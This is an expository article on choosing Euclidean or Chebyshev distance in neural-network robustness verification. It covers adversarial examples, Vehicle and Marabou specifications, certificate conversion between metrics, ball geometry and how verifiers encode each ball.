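# Euclidean or Chebyshev (L-infinity) distance in neural-network verification: choosing how to measure closeness

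## What a robustness specification says

Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including untested ones. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer. Proving robustness requires a way to measure the size of a change, so researchers must choose a distance between inputs. The two usual choices are Euclidean distance (L2) and Chebyshev distance (L-infinity). Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, to which every changed coordinate contributes. Chebyshev distance is the largest change to any single coordinate.

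### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and returns ten scores, one per digit.

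Nobody can prove that an image classifier is correct in general, because there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that this is why people train networks on examples. Robustness is a weaker property that can be specified without such a definition. It starts from one image whose label a person already knows and requires the network to give the same label to images close to it.

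Networks with excellent test accuracy can fail even this requirement, as Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013. Vehicle's tutorial chapter *Proving Neural Network Robustness* illustrates their finding with a handwritten 0 that a network recognises with high confidence until a perturbation makes it output 5, although a person still sees a 0. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows one for a traffic-sign classifier, where a change of Euclidean distance 0.88 switches the output from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

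### The two distances and the ball

For two inputs x and z with n coordinates each, the definitions are:

- Euclidean (L2): √((x₁ − z₁)² + … + (xₙ − zₙ)²)
- Chebyshev (L-infinity): the maximum over i of |xᵢ − zᵢ|

The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second, so the Euclidean distance between them is √(1 + 4) = √5, about 2.24, and the Chebyshev distance is 2. If the second point moves to (3, 4), both coordinates differ by 2. The Euclidean distance grows to √8, about 2.83, while the Chebyshev distance is still 2.

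All inputs within a chosen distance ε of a centre c form a ball of radius ε. Local robustness is the property that the network gives the same class to every input in that ball, and an adversarial example is an input in the ball that breaks it. Albarghouthi writes the property in a notation that programmers have long used for ordinary software:

{ distance(x, c) ≤ ε }  r ← f(x)  { class(r) = y }

The first bracket is the precondition, which specifies the inputs x to check. The middle part runs the network f on x. The last bracket is the postcondition, which must hold for every x that meets the precondition. Here it requires the label y to have the highest score. Another version of the postcondition compares f(x) with the network's own answer at c. The two versions agree whenever the network classifies c correctly. If it misclassifies c, the version with the known label fails because c is in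 its own ball, but the other version can still hold if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

The precondition usually also restricts the ball to valid inputs, since a pixel cannot be darker than black. With a radius of 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 may range from 0.4 to 0.6, but a pixel at 0.02 may range only from 0 to 0.12.

To interpret a robustness radius, one needs to know both the metric and the scale of the inputs. If each of the 784 pixels shifts by 0.1, the new image is 0.1 away in L-infinity and 2.8 away in L2, so "robust at radius 0.1" is a very different claim in the two metrics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the annual competition for verification tools, describes benchmarks that show why scale matters. One image benchmark uses an L-infinity radius of 1/255,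 while another, on traffic signs, uses L-infinity radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would include every possible image, so the traffic-sign radii presumably refer to pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If so, the smallest radius equals the other benchmark's 1/255, and the largest is about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Images are easier to handle because all their coordinates have the same unit. Albarghouthi also discusses a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, whose inputs include speeds, angles and the distance to the other aircraft. A change of 1 is negligible for a distance of 55,947 feet but large for an angle in radians. A single radius for all the inputs therefore makes little sense in either metric unless someone first rescales them to comparable ranges.

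### A digit specification in Vehicle

Vehicle is a language for writing such specifications. Its compiler turns a specification into queries for Marabou, a separate program that does the proving (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, *Vehicle*). The tutorial's MNIST specification is short enough to follow in full.

The specification first defines an image as a 28 by 28 array of real numbers and a label as one of ten values. A definition called `validImage` requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. Another, `advises`, holds for an image and a label when the network's score for that label is strictly greater than its score for every other label, so a tie counts as a failure. The user supplies the radius, `epsilon`, as a parameter when running the tool.

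Closeness takes one line. The definition `boundedByEpsilon` applies to a perturbation x, that is, to the difference between the original image and the altered one:

`forall i j . -epsilon <= x ! i ! j <= epsilon`

Here `x ! i ! j` is the value in row i and column j. The line puts the same limits on every pixel separately, which defines an L-infinity ball. `robustAround` then requires the network to output the original label for every perturbation that is within the limits and produces a valid image. The last step applies this requirement to each image in a dataset and reports a separate verdict for each, because one fragile image would make a single verdict for the whole dataset false.

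The tutorial runs the specification on two images with `epsilon` set to 0.005, and Marabou verifies both. It checks nine queries per image, the same as the number of rival digits. Each query describes a counterexample, which in this case is an allowed image on which some rival digit scores at least as high as the correct one. The property holds if no query has a solution.

The tutorial leaves the Euclidean version as an exercise and warns that some redefinitions will not work, because Marabou handles linear arithmetic and a Euclidean ball involves squares. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Vehicle gives an error when a specification contains non-linear constraints. A user of these tools may therefore settle on L-infinity simply because the Euclidean specification does not compile. This software limitation has no bearing on which distance better describes the changes that the user worries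 about.

A radius of 0.005 covers very little. Image files normally store brightness in 256 steps, and one step is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale. The ball therefore contains the original digit with each pixel at most one step lighter or darker, plus intermediate values that such files can't store. A new handwritten 7 will almost certainly differ from every stored 7 by far more than that in at least one pixel, and then no proof about the stored images applies to it. A larger radius raises the chance that new data will fall inside a verified region, as Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* notes. But the guarantee still covers only the neighbourhoods of particular inputs, so a network can be provably robust around all its test images and fragile elsewhere.

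### Attack and proof

One way to check robustness is to look for an input in the ball that the network misclassifies. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If the network scores an image of a 7 at 5.1 for "7" and 3.4 for "1", the margin against "1" is 1.7. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), treats verification as a minimisation problem, which is to find the smallest margin in the ball for each rival class. If all these minima are positive, the network is robust in that ball.

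An attack searches for an input with a negative margin. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that reduces the margin most, and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. If the attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can check that the network is not robust in that ball. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness because, as Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe*, such searches are local and often get stuck far from the true minimum. Similarly, finding an adversarial example gives only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, which Wu and colleagues define as the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Their altered traffic sign shows that this radius is at most 0.88 in Euclidean distance, but a closer adversarial example may exist.

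A proof establishes a lower limit on the margin that holds across the whole ball. If this limit is above zero for every rival class, the proof certifies that the ball contains no adversarial example, so no future attack can find one there. In both metrics, this guarantee is qualified by rounding. Daggitt and colleagues note that Vehicle's proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and other researchers have found that this mismatch can undermine verifiers. Rounding also causes trouble in the competition, where a verifier and the reference software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers now accept a counterexample only if its input meets the specification exactly. If its output meets it only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers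 do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

A complete verifier decides every query if it has enough time, so when it does not certify an input, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", as a small example from Albarghouthi shows. Many incomplete verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's values layer by layer. Suppose the final limits are 0.1 to 0.2 for class 1 and 0.3 to 0.4 for class 2. Class 2 scores higher on every input in the ball, which completes the proof. If the limits for class 2 are instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap and the verifier cannot conclude anything. The limits are guaranteed to contain the network's true scores, but they can be so wide that no actual input produces the overlapping scores.

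The survey by Li and colleagues reports that complete verification is NP-complete, so every known method becomes impractically slow on some networks. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. A complete verifier with a time limit can also stop without an answer. The competition's scoring allows for this by giving zero points, rather than a penalty, for a timeout or an "unknown". A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result.

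Most people in the field would use attack and proof together. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that came ninth of 13 in the 2026 competition, first runs projected gradient descent. If that finds no counterexample, it tries bound propagation, and if the bounds are not tight enough, it returns "unknown".

Papers usually summarise these verdicts over a whole test set as verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius and metric. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack finds adversarial examples for 20 of those, and a verifier certifies 55. The verified accuracy is 55%. No verifier could raise it above 70%, because the attack has shown that 20 of the 90 correctly classified images are not robust. The remaining 15 images are undecided. Competition organisers prefer to test verifiers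 on undecided images like these. For the benchmark with radius 1/255, its designers removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded and every image that a basic bound-propagation method could certify.

Verified accuracy can fall very fast as the radius grows. In Vehicle's tutorial, a small network is tested on 500 images from Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format as the digits. At four increasing radii, Vehicle proves robustness for 413 of the images (82.6%), 149 (29.8%), 19 (3.8%) and none. The drop is probably due to a fragile network rather than a weak verifier, since Vehicle's developers describe Marabou as a complete verifier, which means that, timeouts aside, any image it fails to certify has a real adversarial example in the ball.

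## Which inputs each ball contains

Some papers report verified accuracy at an L2 radius and others at an L-infinity radius. To compare their results, or to reuse a certificate from one metric in the other, we need to know which inputs the two balls share. This depends only on the balls' geometry, so the answer is exact and holds for every network.

### Two inclusions

Write d₁, …, dₙ for the changes to an input's n coordinates and m for the Chebyshev distance. The squared Euclidean distance is the sum d₁² + … + dₙ². One of its terms is m², so the sum is at least m². There are n terms and none exceeds m², so the sum is at most n·m². Taking square roots gives:

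m ≤ Euclidean distance ≤ √n · m

The left inequality means that the L-infinity ball of radius r contains every input in the L2 ball with the same centre and radius. The right inequality means that the L2 ball of radius r√n around that centre contains every input in the L-infinity ball of radius r.

Neither inclusion can be tightened. If only one coordinate changes, by r, both distances equal r, so a box of smaller radius would miss part of the L2 ball. If every coordinate changes by r, the L2 distance is r√n, so an L2 ball of radius less than r√n would miss the corners of the box. In three dimensions, the corners of a cube are only about 1.7 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces. Keith Ball (1997) points out in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* that the cube resembles a ball less as the dimension grows.

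For radii up to 0.5, restricting inputs to valid pixel values does not shrink this gap, even though it cuts off part of the box. A pixel between 0 and 1 can always move by 0.5 in at least one direction, so the box around any image contains a valid image in which every pixel changes by the full radius.

The table applies the two inclusions to MNIST's 784 inputs and to two larger input sizes. CIFAR-10 images are small colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, usually receive colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs.

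| Inputs (n) | √n | L2 distance to the corners of an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 | Radius of the largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

At ImageNet size, an L2 ball of radius 0.5 does not contain the image in which every colour value changes by one brightness step. The same L2 radius is a stricter limit on changes of this kind when the image is larger. If the original and changed images are both enlarged by turning each pixel into a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the L-infinity distance between them stays the same, but the L2 distance doubles because the sum of squares has four times as many terms. Dividing the L2 distance by √n, where n is the number of coordinates, removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square change per coordinate, which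 is easier to compare across image sizes.

### Reusing a certificate in the other metric

The inclusions tell us which certificates carry over:

- An L-infinity certificate of radius ε is also an L2 certificate of radius ε.
- An L2 certificate of radius r is also an L-infinity certificate of radius r/√n.

Without more information about the network, the largest L2 radius guaranteed by an L-infinity certificate of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 0.031, although the certificate covers some inputs at an L2 distance of 1.74. Converting that L2 radius back to L-infinity gives about 0.14/255, 55 times smaller than the original radius.

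How much of this loss occurs depends on the network. Suppose a digit classifier's margin depends on a single pixel and stays positive as long as that pixel changes by less than 0.1. The network is then robust up to radius 0.1 in both metrics. Converting the L-infinity certificate to L2 loses nothing, but converting the L2 certificate to L-infinity gives a radius of 0.0036, which is 28 times too small. Now suppose the margin depends on the image's average brightness and stays positive as long as the average changes by less than 0.1. The smallest L2 change that moves the average by 0.1 shifts every pixel by 0.1 and has a length of 2.8. The L2 certificate then converts to L-infinity without loss, but the L-infinity certificate gives an L2 radius 28 times too small.

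Most networks are presumably between these extremes, so it is better to certify directly in the required metric. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this for randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and certifies the resulting classifier. It uses the gradient of the smoothed classifier and the observation that the smallest certified L-infinity radius must occur along a direction whose entries are all +1 or −1, which points from the centre of the box to a corner.

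Researchers convert certificates between the two distances in practice. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes how to obtain L-infinity results from randomized smoothing, which mainly gives L2 guarantees. For inputs with n dimensions, certifying an L2 radius of ε√n also certifies an L-infinity radius of ε, though this gives a lower estimate of the true certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of about 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74.

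*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) compares several certified networks. Smoothing has the highest certified accuracy at radius 2/255, 62.6% against 60.5% for the next method. At 8/255 it reaches only about 25%, against 40.06% for a network designed for L-infinity distance. The comparison can't isolate the effect of converting Euclidean certificates to L-infinity ones, because the networks and training methods differ and smoothing certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty. Still, the results are consistent with conversion reducing certified accuracy slightly at small radii and substantially at large ones.

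### Five changes to a digit

The table lists the Euclidean and Chebyshev distances between a simplified handwritten 1 and five altered versions of it. The 1 is a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black 28 by 28 background.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by one brightness step (1/255) | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| The image gets brighter by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
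| One background pixel turns white | 1 | 1 |
| A 4 by 4 patch of background turns white | 1 | 4 |
| The stroke moves one pixel sideways | 1 | 6.3 |

The brightness shift has an L2 distance of 2.7 instead of 2.8 because the 60 white pixels cannot get any brighter. When the stroke moves sideways, 20 pixels on one side turn white and 20 on the other turn black, so the L2 distance is √40.

An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains the faint change and the brightness shift but none of the other three. An L2 ball of radius 1 contains the faint change and the single white pixel but not the brightness shift. Someone worried about lighting would therefore want a different ball from someone worried about a dead pixel, even though both might describe their worry as "a small change".

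Neither metric suits the patch or the sideways move. Any L-infinity ball that contains them has a radius of at least 1, so it contains every valid image. An L2 ball of radius 6.4 contains them and excludes some valid images, but it also contains the image in which two of the stroke's three columns have disappeared. In L2 distance, deleting those 40 white pixels is exactly as large a change as moving the stroke, and deleting all 60 is only slightly larger, at 7.7. Neither metric takes account of where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would leave both distances unchanged.

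People who write robustness requirements care about several of these changes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists brightness variation and blur among typical image corruptions. It also describes a standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, with a separate category called spatial robustness for geometric changes such as translation and rotation. A verifier could check translations using a separate specification that lists the moved images or describes the movement with a few parameters. Enlarging an L2 or L-infinity ball until it contains the moved images would also bring in a great many unrelated ones.

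### Comparing the balls by volume

The L2 ball fits inside the L-infinity ball of the same radius, which is a box, and touches the centre of each face, as American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* describes. It fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 52% in three, and 0.25% in ten. With 784 inputs the fraction is about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹, so almost all of the L-infinity ball's volume lies outside the L2 ball.

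This makes equal radii look like an unfair comparison, so one might prefer to match the volumes instead. A box of radius r has volume (2r)ⁿ. Keith Ball gives the volume of an L2 ball of radius 1 as roughly (√(2πe/n))ⁿ for large n, so an L2 ball of radius R has Rⁿ times that. Setting the two volumes equal and taking n-th roots gives:

R ≈ r · √(2n/(πe)) ≈ 0.48 · r√n

For MNIST, the L2 ball with the same volume as a box of radius 0.1 has a radius of about 1.36. For CIFAR-10 and a box of radius 8/255, the L2 radius is about 0.84. Neither set contains the other at these radii. In the MNIST case, the single white pixel is outside the box but, at an L2 distance of 1, inside the ball. The brightness shift is inside the box but, at an L2 distance of 2.7, outside the ball.

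The box and the L2 ball share almost none of their volume. If a coordinate's change is equally likely to be anywhere between −r and r, its square averages r²/3. A random point in the box is therefore about √(n/3)·r, or 0.58·r√n, from the centre, which is beyond the L2 ball's radius of 0.48·r√n. With hundreds of coordinates, this distance hardly varies between random points, so nearly the whole box is outside the ball.

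The L2 ball is also almost entirely outside the box. If the two have equal volume, Keith Ball's calculation implies that each coordinate of a random point in the ball has about a 96% chance of being within the box's limits. On average, roughly 30 of an image's 784 pixels are therefore outside those limits, and a single one is enough to put the image outside the box.

Choosing radii that give the two balls equal volume is therefore not a neutral way to convert between the metrics. Volume also has little to do with robustness, because a single adversarial example breaks robustness however small the region it lies in. It is more useful to know when one ball contains the other, because a certificate for the outer ball implies one for the inner ball.

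### Covering random noise

Suppose a sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. How large must each ball be to contain the noisy inputs?

Each squared change averages σ², so the squared length of the noise averages nσ² and its L2 length is close to σ√n. Spokoiny (2023), in *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector*, states a bound that shows how close. For noise of this kind, with any x > 0, the following holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ:

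squared length ≤ σ² · (n + 2√(nx) + 2x)

Taking x = 4.6 makes the failure probability 1%. With 784 inputs, the length is then at most 30.2σ, only 8% above σ√n = 28σ. A matching lower bound shows that the noise is also rarely much shorter than 28σ, so nearly all noisy inputs lie in a thin L2 shell around the original input.

The largest change to any coordinate grows far more slowly with n. The 2017 post *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this change is at most σ times √(2 ln 2n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)). The post also proves a lower limit that grows like √(ln n), so the upper limit cannot be made much smaller. For 784 inputs and a failure probability of 1%, the upper limit is 6.9σ, which is rather loose. Because the coordinates are independent, one can also calculate the radius directly. If a single coordinate stays within t with probability p, all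 n do with probability pⁿ, and setting p⁷⁸⁴ = 0.99 gives t ≈ 4.4σ.

The next table gives the radii at which each ball contains at least 99% of noisy inputs. The L2 column uses Spokoiny's bound, and the L-infinity column uses the direct calculation.

| Inputs (n) | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 30.2σ | 4.4σ |
| 3,072 | 57.6σ | 4.7σ |
| 150,528 | 390σ | 5.4σ |

These radii are still large enough if the sensor clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, because clipping only moves a pixel closer to its original value.

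Both balls contain many inputs that the noise would almost never produce. With σ = 0.02, or about five brightness steps, the MNIST radii are 0.60 in L2 and 0.087 in L-infinity. The L2 ball includes images in which one pixel changes by 0.60, or 30 standard deviations. The L-infinity ball includes the image in which every pixel is 0.087 brighter, at an L2 distance of 2.4, over four times the typical length of the noise. A certificate for either ball covers the noise, but neither certificate implies the other. Converting the L2 certificate gives an L-infinity radius of only 0.022, and almost every noisy image changes some pixel by more than that.

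The comparison changes when the noise is not independent across pixels. Suppose that a flickering light shifts all n pixels by the same random amount, again with standard deviation σ. The largest change to any pixel is the size of that shift, which stays below 2.6σ in 99% of cases regardless of n, so the box needs a smaller radius than it did for independent noise. The L2 length is √n times the size of the shift, so the L2 ball for 784 inputs needs a radius of 72σ instead of 30σ. Both radii change even though each pixel's noise has the same distribution as in the independent case.

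### Inputs in unlike units

So far every coordinate has had the same unit. When inputs have different units, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance network, the engineer must first decide which changes count as equally large. One way is to divide each input by its own scale. Suppose the scales are 60,000 feet for distance, 1,200 feet per second for speed and 6.28 radians for angle, and the radius after rescaling is 0.01.

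In the original units, the L-infinity ball becomes a box with a different interval for each input: 600 feet, 12 feet per second and 0.063 radians either way. It includes inputs in which all three changes reach their limits together. The L2 ball becomes an ellipsoid, which satisfies

(d₁/s₁)² + … + (dₙ/sₙ)² ≤ ε²

where sᵢ is the scale of input i. The ellipsoid has the same limits as the box when only one input changes. If all three change by equal fractions of their limits, none can go beyond 58% (1/√3), or about 346 feet for the distance. An L2 specification therefore includes a judgement about trade-offs, namely that a large error in distance leaves less room for an error in angle. This may be reasonable if a single cause produces a limited total amount of error. It is harder to justify for separate instruments, where a faulty altimeter does nothing to make a compass more accurate.

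If the engineer divides distance by 6,000 feet instead of 60,000, the same radius of 0.01 covers 60 feet rather than 600, and a proof covers far fewer situations. A similar change of scale can go unnoticed with images, because many networks receive pixels after preprocessing has subtracted an average and divided by a standard deviation. If this divisor is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 in the network's inputs is 0.025 on the original 0-to-1 pixel scale. When the three colour channels have different divisors, an L-infinity ball in the network's inputs is a box with sides of unequal length in the original pixels, and an L2 ball is an ellipsoid.

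For boxes, one can skip the rescaling and write down an interval for each input. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines its box with a separate radius for each coordinate. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) uses separate lower and upper limits for each input, which need not be equally far from the reference input. Such limits can describe a gauge that may read up to 5 units too high but never too low, whereas a ball around the reading would include errors that the gauge cannot make.

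Ellipsoids have a different advantage because they can be tilted. Suppose two thermometers in the same housing drift by up to 2 degrees, almost always in the same direction. A box with limits of 2 degrees includes the case where one reads 2 degrees too high and the other 2 degrees too low. A narrow ellipse whose long axis runs along the line where both errors are equal can exclude this case. Chiu and colleagues mention ellipsoids as a possible extension of their method for L2 balls.

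Changing the scales or axes does not remove the √n gap between round sets and boxes. Stretching the coordinates stretches both shapes together, so each inclusion holds as before. Keith Ball shows that any ellipsoid inside a cube, whatever its orientation, must be enlarged by a factor of at least √n before it contains the cube.

Approximating a round set with flat faces takes a great many faces. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. A theorem in Ball's lectures shows that a symmetric shape with flat faces needs at least e^(n/8) of them to contain an L2 ball and lie inside another L2 ball of twice the radius. For 784 inputs, that is more than 10⁴² faces. A verifier that accepts only linear constraints on the inputs themselves needs one constraint per face, so even this rough approximation of a Euclidean ball is impractical.

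## How each ball is encoded in a verifier

A verifier receives the ball as a set of constraints on the input. Some verification algorithms can represent only flat sides, so they can encode the L-infinity ball, which is a box, but cannot represent the curved surface of an L2 ball. For other algorithms, the two balls are about equally easy to handle.

### The query as a set of constraints

An L-infinity ball of radius ε around a centre c contains the inputs x that satisfy, for every coordinate i:

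cᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε

That makes 2n linear inequalities, each about a single coordinate. An L2 ball needs only one inequality, but it is quadratic and involves every coordinate at once:

(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)² ≤ ε²

The rest of the query describes the network. Most networks that researchers verify use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each neuron applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The ReLU is either inactive and outputs 0, or active and passes its input on unchanged. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the whole network is a linear function. The query therefore splits into a finite number of cases, which contain only linear constraints if the ball is L-infinity. An L2 ball adds its quadratic inequality to every case.

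The limits on valid pixel values also fit a box better than an L2 ball. A box cut off at these limits is still a box, but an L2 ball cut off at them is neither a ball nor a box.

### Solvers for linear arithmetic

Satisfiability solvers such as Marabou either find values that meet every constraint of a counterexample query or prove that there are none. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how their solver Reluplex does this. Solving a separate linear problem for every combination of ReLU states could mean 2³⁰⁰ problems for one of their aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex instead ignores the ReLUs at first and works on the linear part. It derives limits on each neuron's value, which often show that a ReLU can only be in one state, and splits the remaining ReLUs into cases only when it has to.

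A box suits Reluplex because each of its inequalities bounds a single variable. Narrower bounds on the inputs give narrower bounds on the neurons, which fix more ReLUs as active or inactive before any splitting. An L2 ball would add a quadratic constraint to each linear problem, which Reluplex's linear solver cannot handle.

According to Katz and colleagues, Reluplex can use any distance that linear constraints and ReLUs can express. This includes L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, added L1 to Reluplex without modifying its code, by writing each absolute value as:

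|x| = ReLU(2x) − x

For x = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. An MNIST image needs 784 of these extra ReLUs, while the network Carlini and colleagues tested had only 72 of its own. Reluplex finished 38 of 90 searches for the nearest adversarial example in L-infinity, but only 6 of 90 in L1. They attribute the slower L1 searches to the extra ReLUs and to larger starting distances, which required more rounds of search.

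The extra ReLUs were probably avoidable. The encoding could instead use a variable tᵢ for each coordinate, with tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ and tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ, and limit the sum of the tᵢ. These constraints are linear and create no new cases, so part of the slowdown may come from the encoding rather than from L1 itself.

Neither encoding works for L2, because L2 distance involves squares. Any formula built from linear operations and a finite number of ReLUs has a graph made of flat pieces, while the graph of x² is curved everywhere, so such a formula can only approximate x², though as closely as one likes.

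### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program minimises or maximises some quantity under constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one whole-number variable for each undecided ReLU. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The variable a must be 0 or 1, and the constraints are:

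y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The four constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. If a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z.

Tjeng and Tedrake use this encoding to find the smallest change that produces an adversarial example. The metric affects only the quantity to minimise:

- For L-infinity, they add one variable that is at least as large as every absolute change, and minimise it.
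- For L1, they add one variable per input, as in the linear encoding above, and minimise the sum.
- For L2, they add no variables and minimise the sum of the squared changes.

None of the three metrics requires extra integer variables, so the number of possible cases is the same for all three. But L2 makes the objective quadratic, which requires a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs.

Tjeng and Tedrake first published search times for L1 only, and stated that performance in L2 and L-infinity was comparable. On a network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons, their slowest search took more than 30,000 seconds, but each of the ten slowest came within 10% of the minimum distance in the first 300 seconds. In a later L-infinity comparison, their method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

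That comparison used two small MNIST networks from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The paper's own measurements narrow down the minimum distance in each metric. This is the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network assigns to a randomly chosen wrong class, and the table gives averages over 100 images. The exact values come from Reluplex, which Weng and colleagues ran only for L-infinity.

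| Network | Metric | Best proved lower bound | Exact minimum | Distance found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | L-infinity | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers | L2 | 0.92 | – | 1.20 |
| 2 layers | L1 | 4.9 | – | 11.5 |
| 3 layers | L-infinity | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers | L2 | 0.71 | – | 1.23 |
| 3 layers | L1 | 3.6 | – | 10.7 |

The average minimum L2 distance must lie between the lower bound and the attack's distance, which makes it 12 to 15 times the L-infinity minimum for the first network and 10 to 18 times for the second. Geometry alone allows any ratio from 1 to 28, so both networks are well away from the extremes, where converting a certificate between the metrics loses nothing.

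When a verifier minimises the L2 distance, the squared terms are in the objective rather than the constraints. If the user instead fixes an L2 radius and asks whether the network is robust within it, a constraint contains the squared terms. Tjeng and Tedrake's later verifier requires the allowed images to form a union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, so it cannot take an L2 ball directly. The user can still compute the minimum L2 distance and compare it with the radius.

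### Interval arithmetic

The mixed-integer encoding needs the limits l and u for every ReLU before the search starts. The quickest way to get them is interval arithmetic, a simple form of bound propagation that keeps one interval per neuron. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. It swaps the ends to find the highest value. The ReLU then replaces any negative end with 0.

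Interval arithmetic passes a box from each layer to the next, so an L-infinity ball, which is already a box, can go in as it is. The resulting interval is exact for each neuron in the first layer, but not in later layers. Suppose two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute x + y and x − y. Ignoring the ReLUs, both have the interval from −2 to 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, although the sum is 2x and stays between −2 and 2. The extra width appears because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, but they cannot both reach 2 on the same input. Tjeng and Tedrake note that the bounds can become overly conservative in deeper layers, and they compute tighter ones with linear or mixed-integer programs where that is worth the time.

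This procedure has to convert an L2 ball to a box at some point. The simplest way is to start from the L-infinity ball of the same radius, which contains the L2 ball. Calculating the exact range of each first-layer neuron over the L2 ball, and using intervals from there on, gives tighter bounds. In the example, a disc of radius 1 limits x + y and x − y to between −1.41 and 1.41, so the interval for their sum is −2.83 to 2.83, compared with −4 to 4 when starting from the box.

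### Linear bounds and the dual norm

Calculating these exact ranges requires the minimum and maximum of a linear function over each ball. Suppose the margin at the centre is m and a change d alters it to:

m + w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ

In an L-infinity ball of radius r, each coordinate can change independently by up to r. The worst change lowers every coordinate with a positive weight by r and raises every one with a negative weight by r. This reduces the margin by r·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is r times the L1 norm of the weights.

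In an L2 ball of radius r, the vector of changes d has L2 length at most r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum w·d is at least −‖w‖₂‖d‖₂, and it equals this bound when d points in the opposite direction to w. The largest fall is therefore r·√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which occurs when d also has length r.

The norm that measures the weights in such a formula is called the dual norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

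With weights (3, 4), a margin of 6 at the centre and a radius of 1, the minimum margin over the box is 6 − (3 + 4) = −1. The network is therefore not robust, and the change (−1, −1) gives an adversarial example. Over the disc, the minimum is 6 − √(9 + 16) = 1, so the network is robust. The worst change in the disc is (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the margin by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The largest certifiable radius is 6/7, or about 0.86, for the box and 6/5 = 1.2 for the disc.

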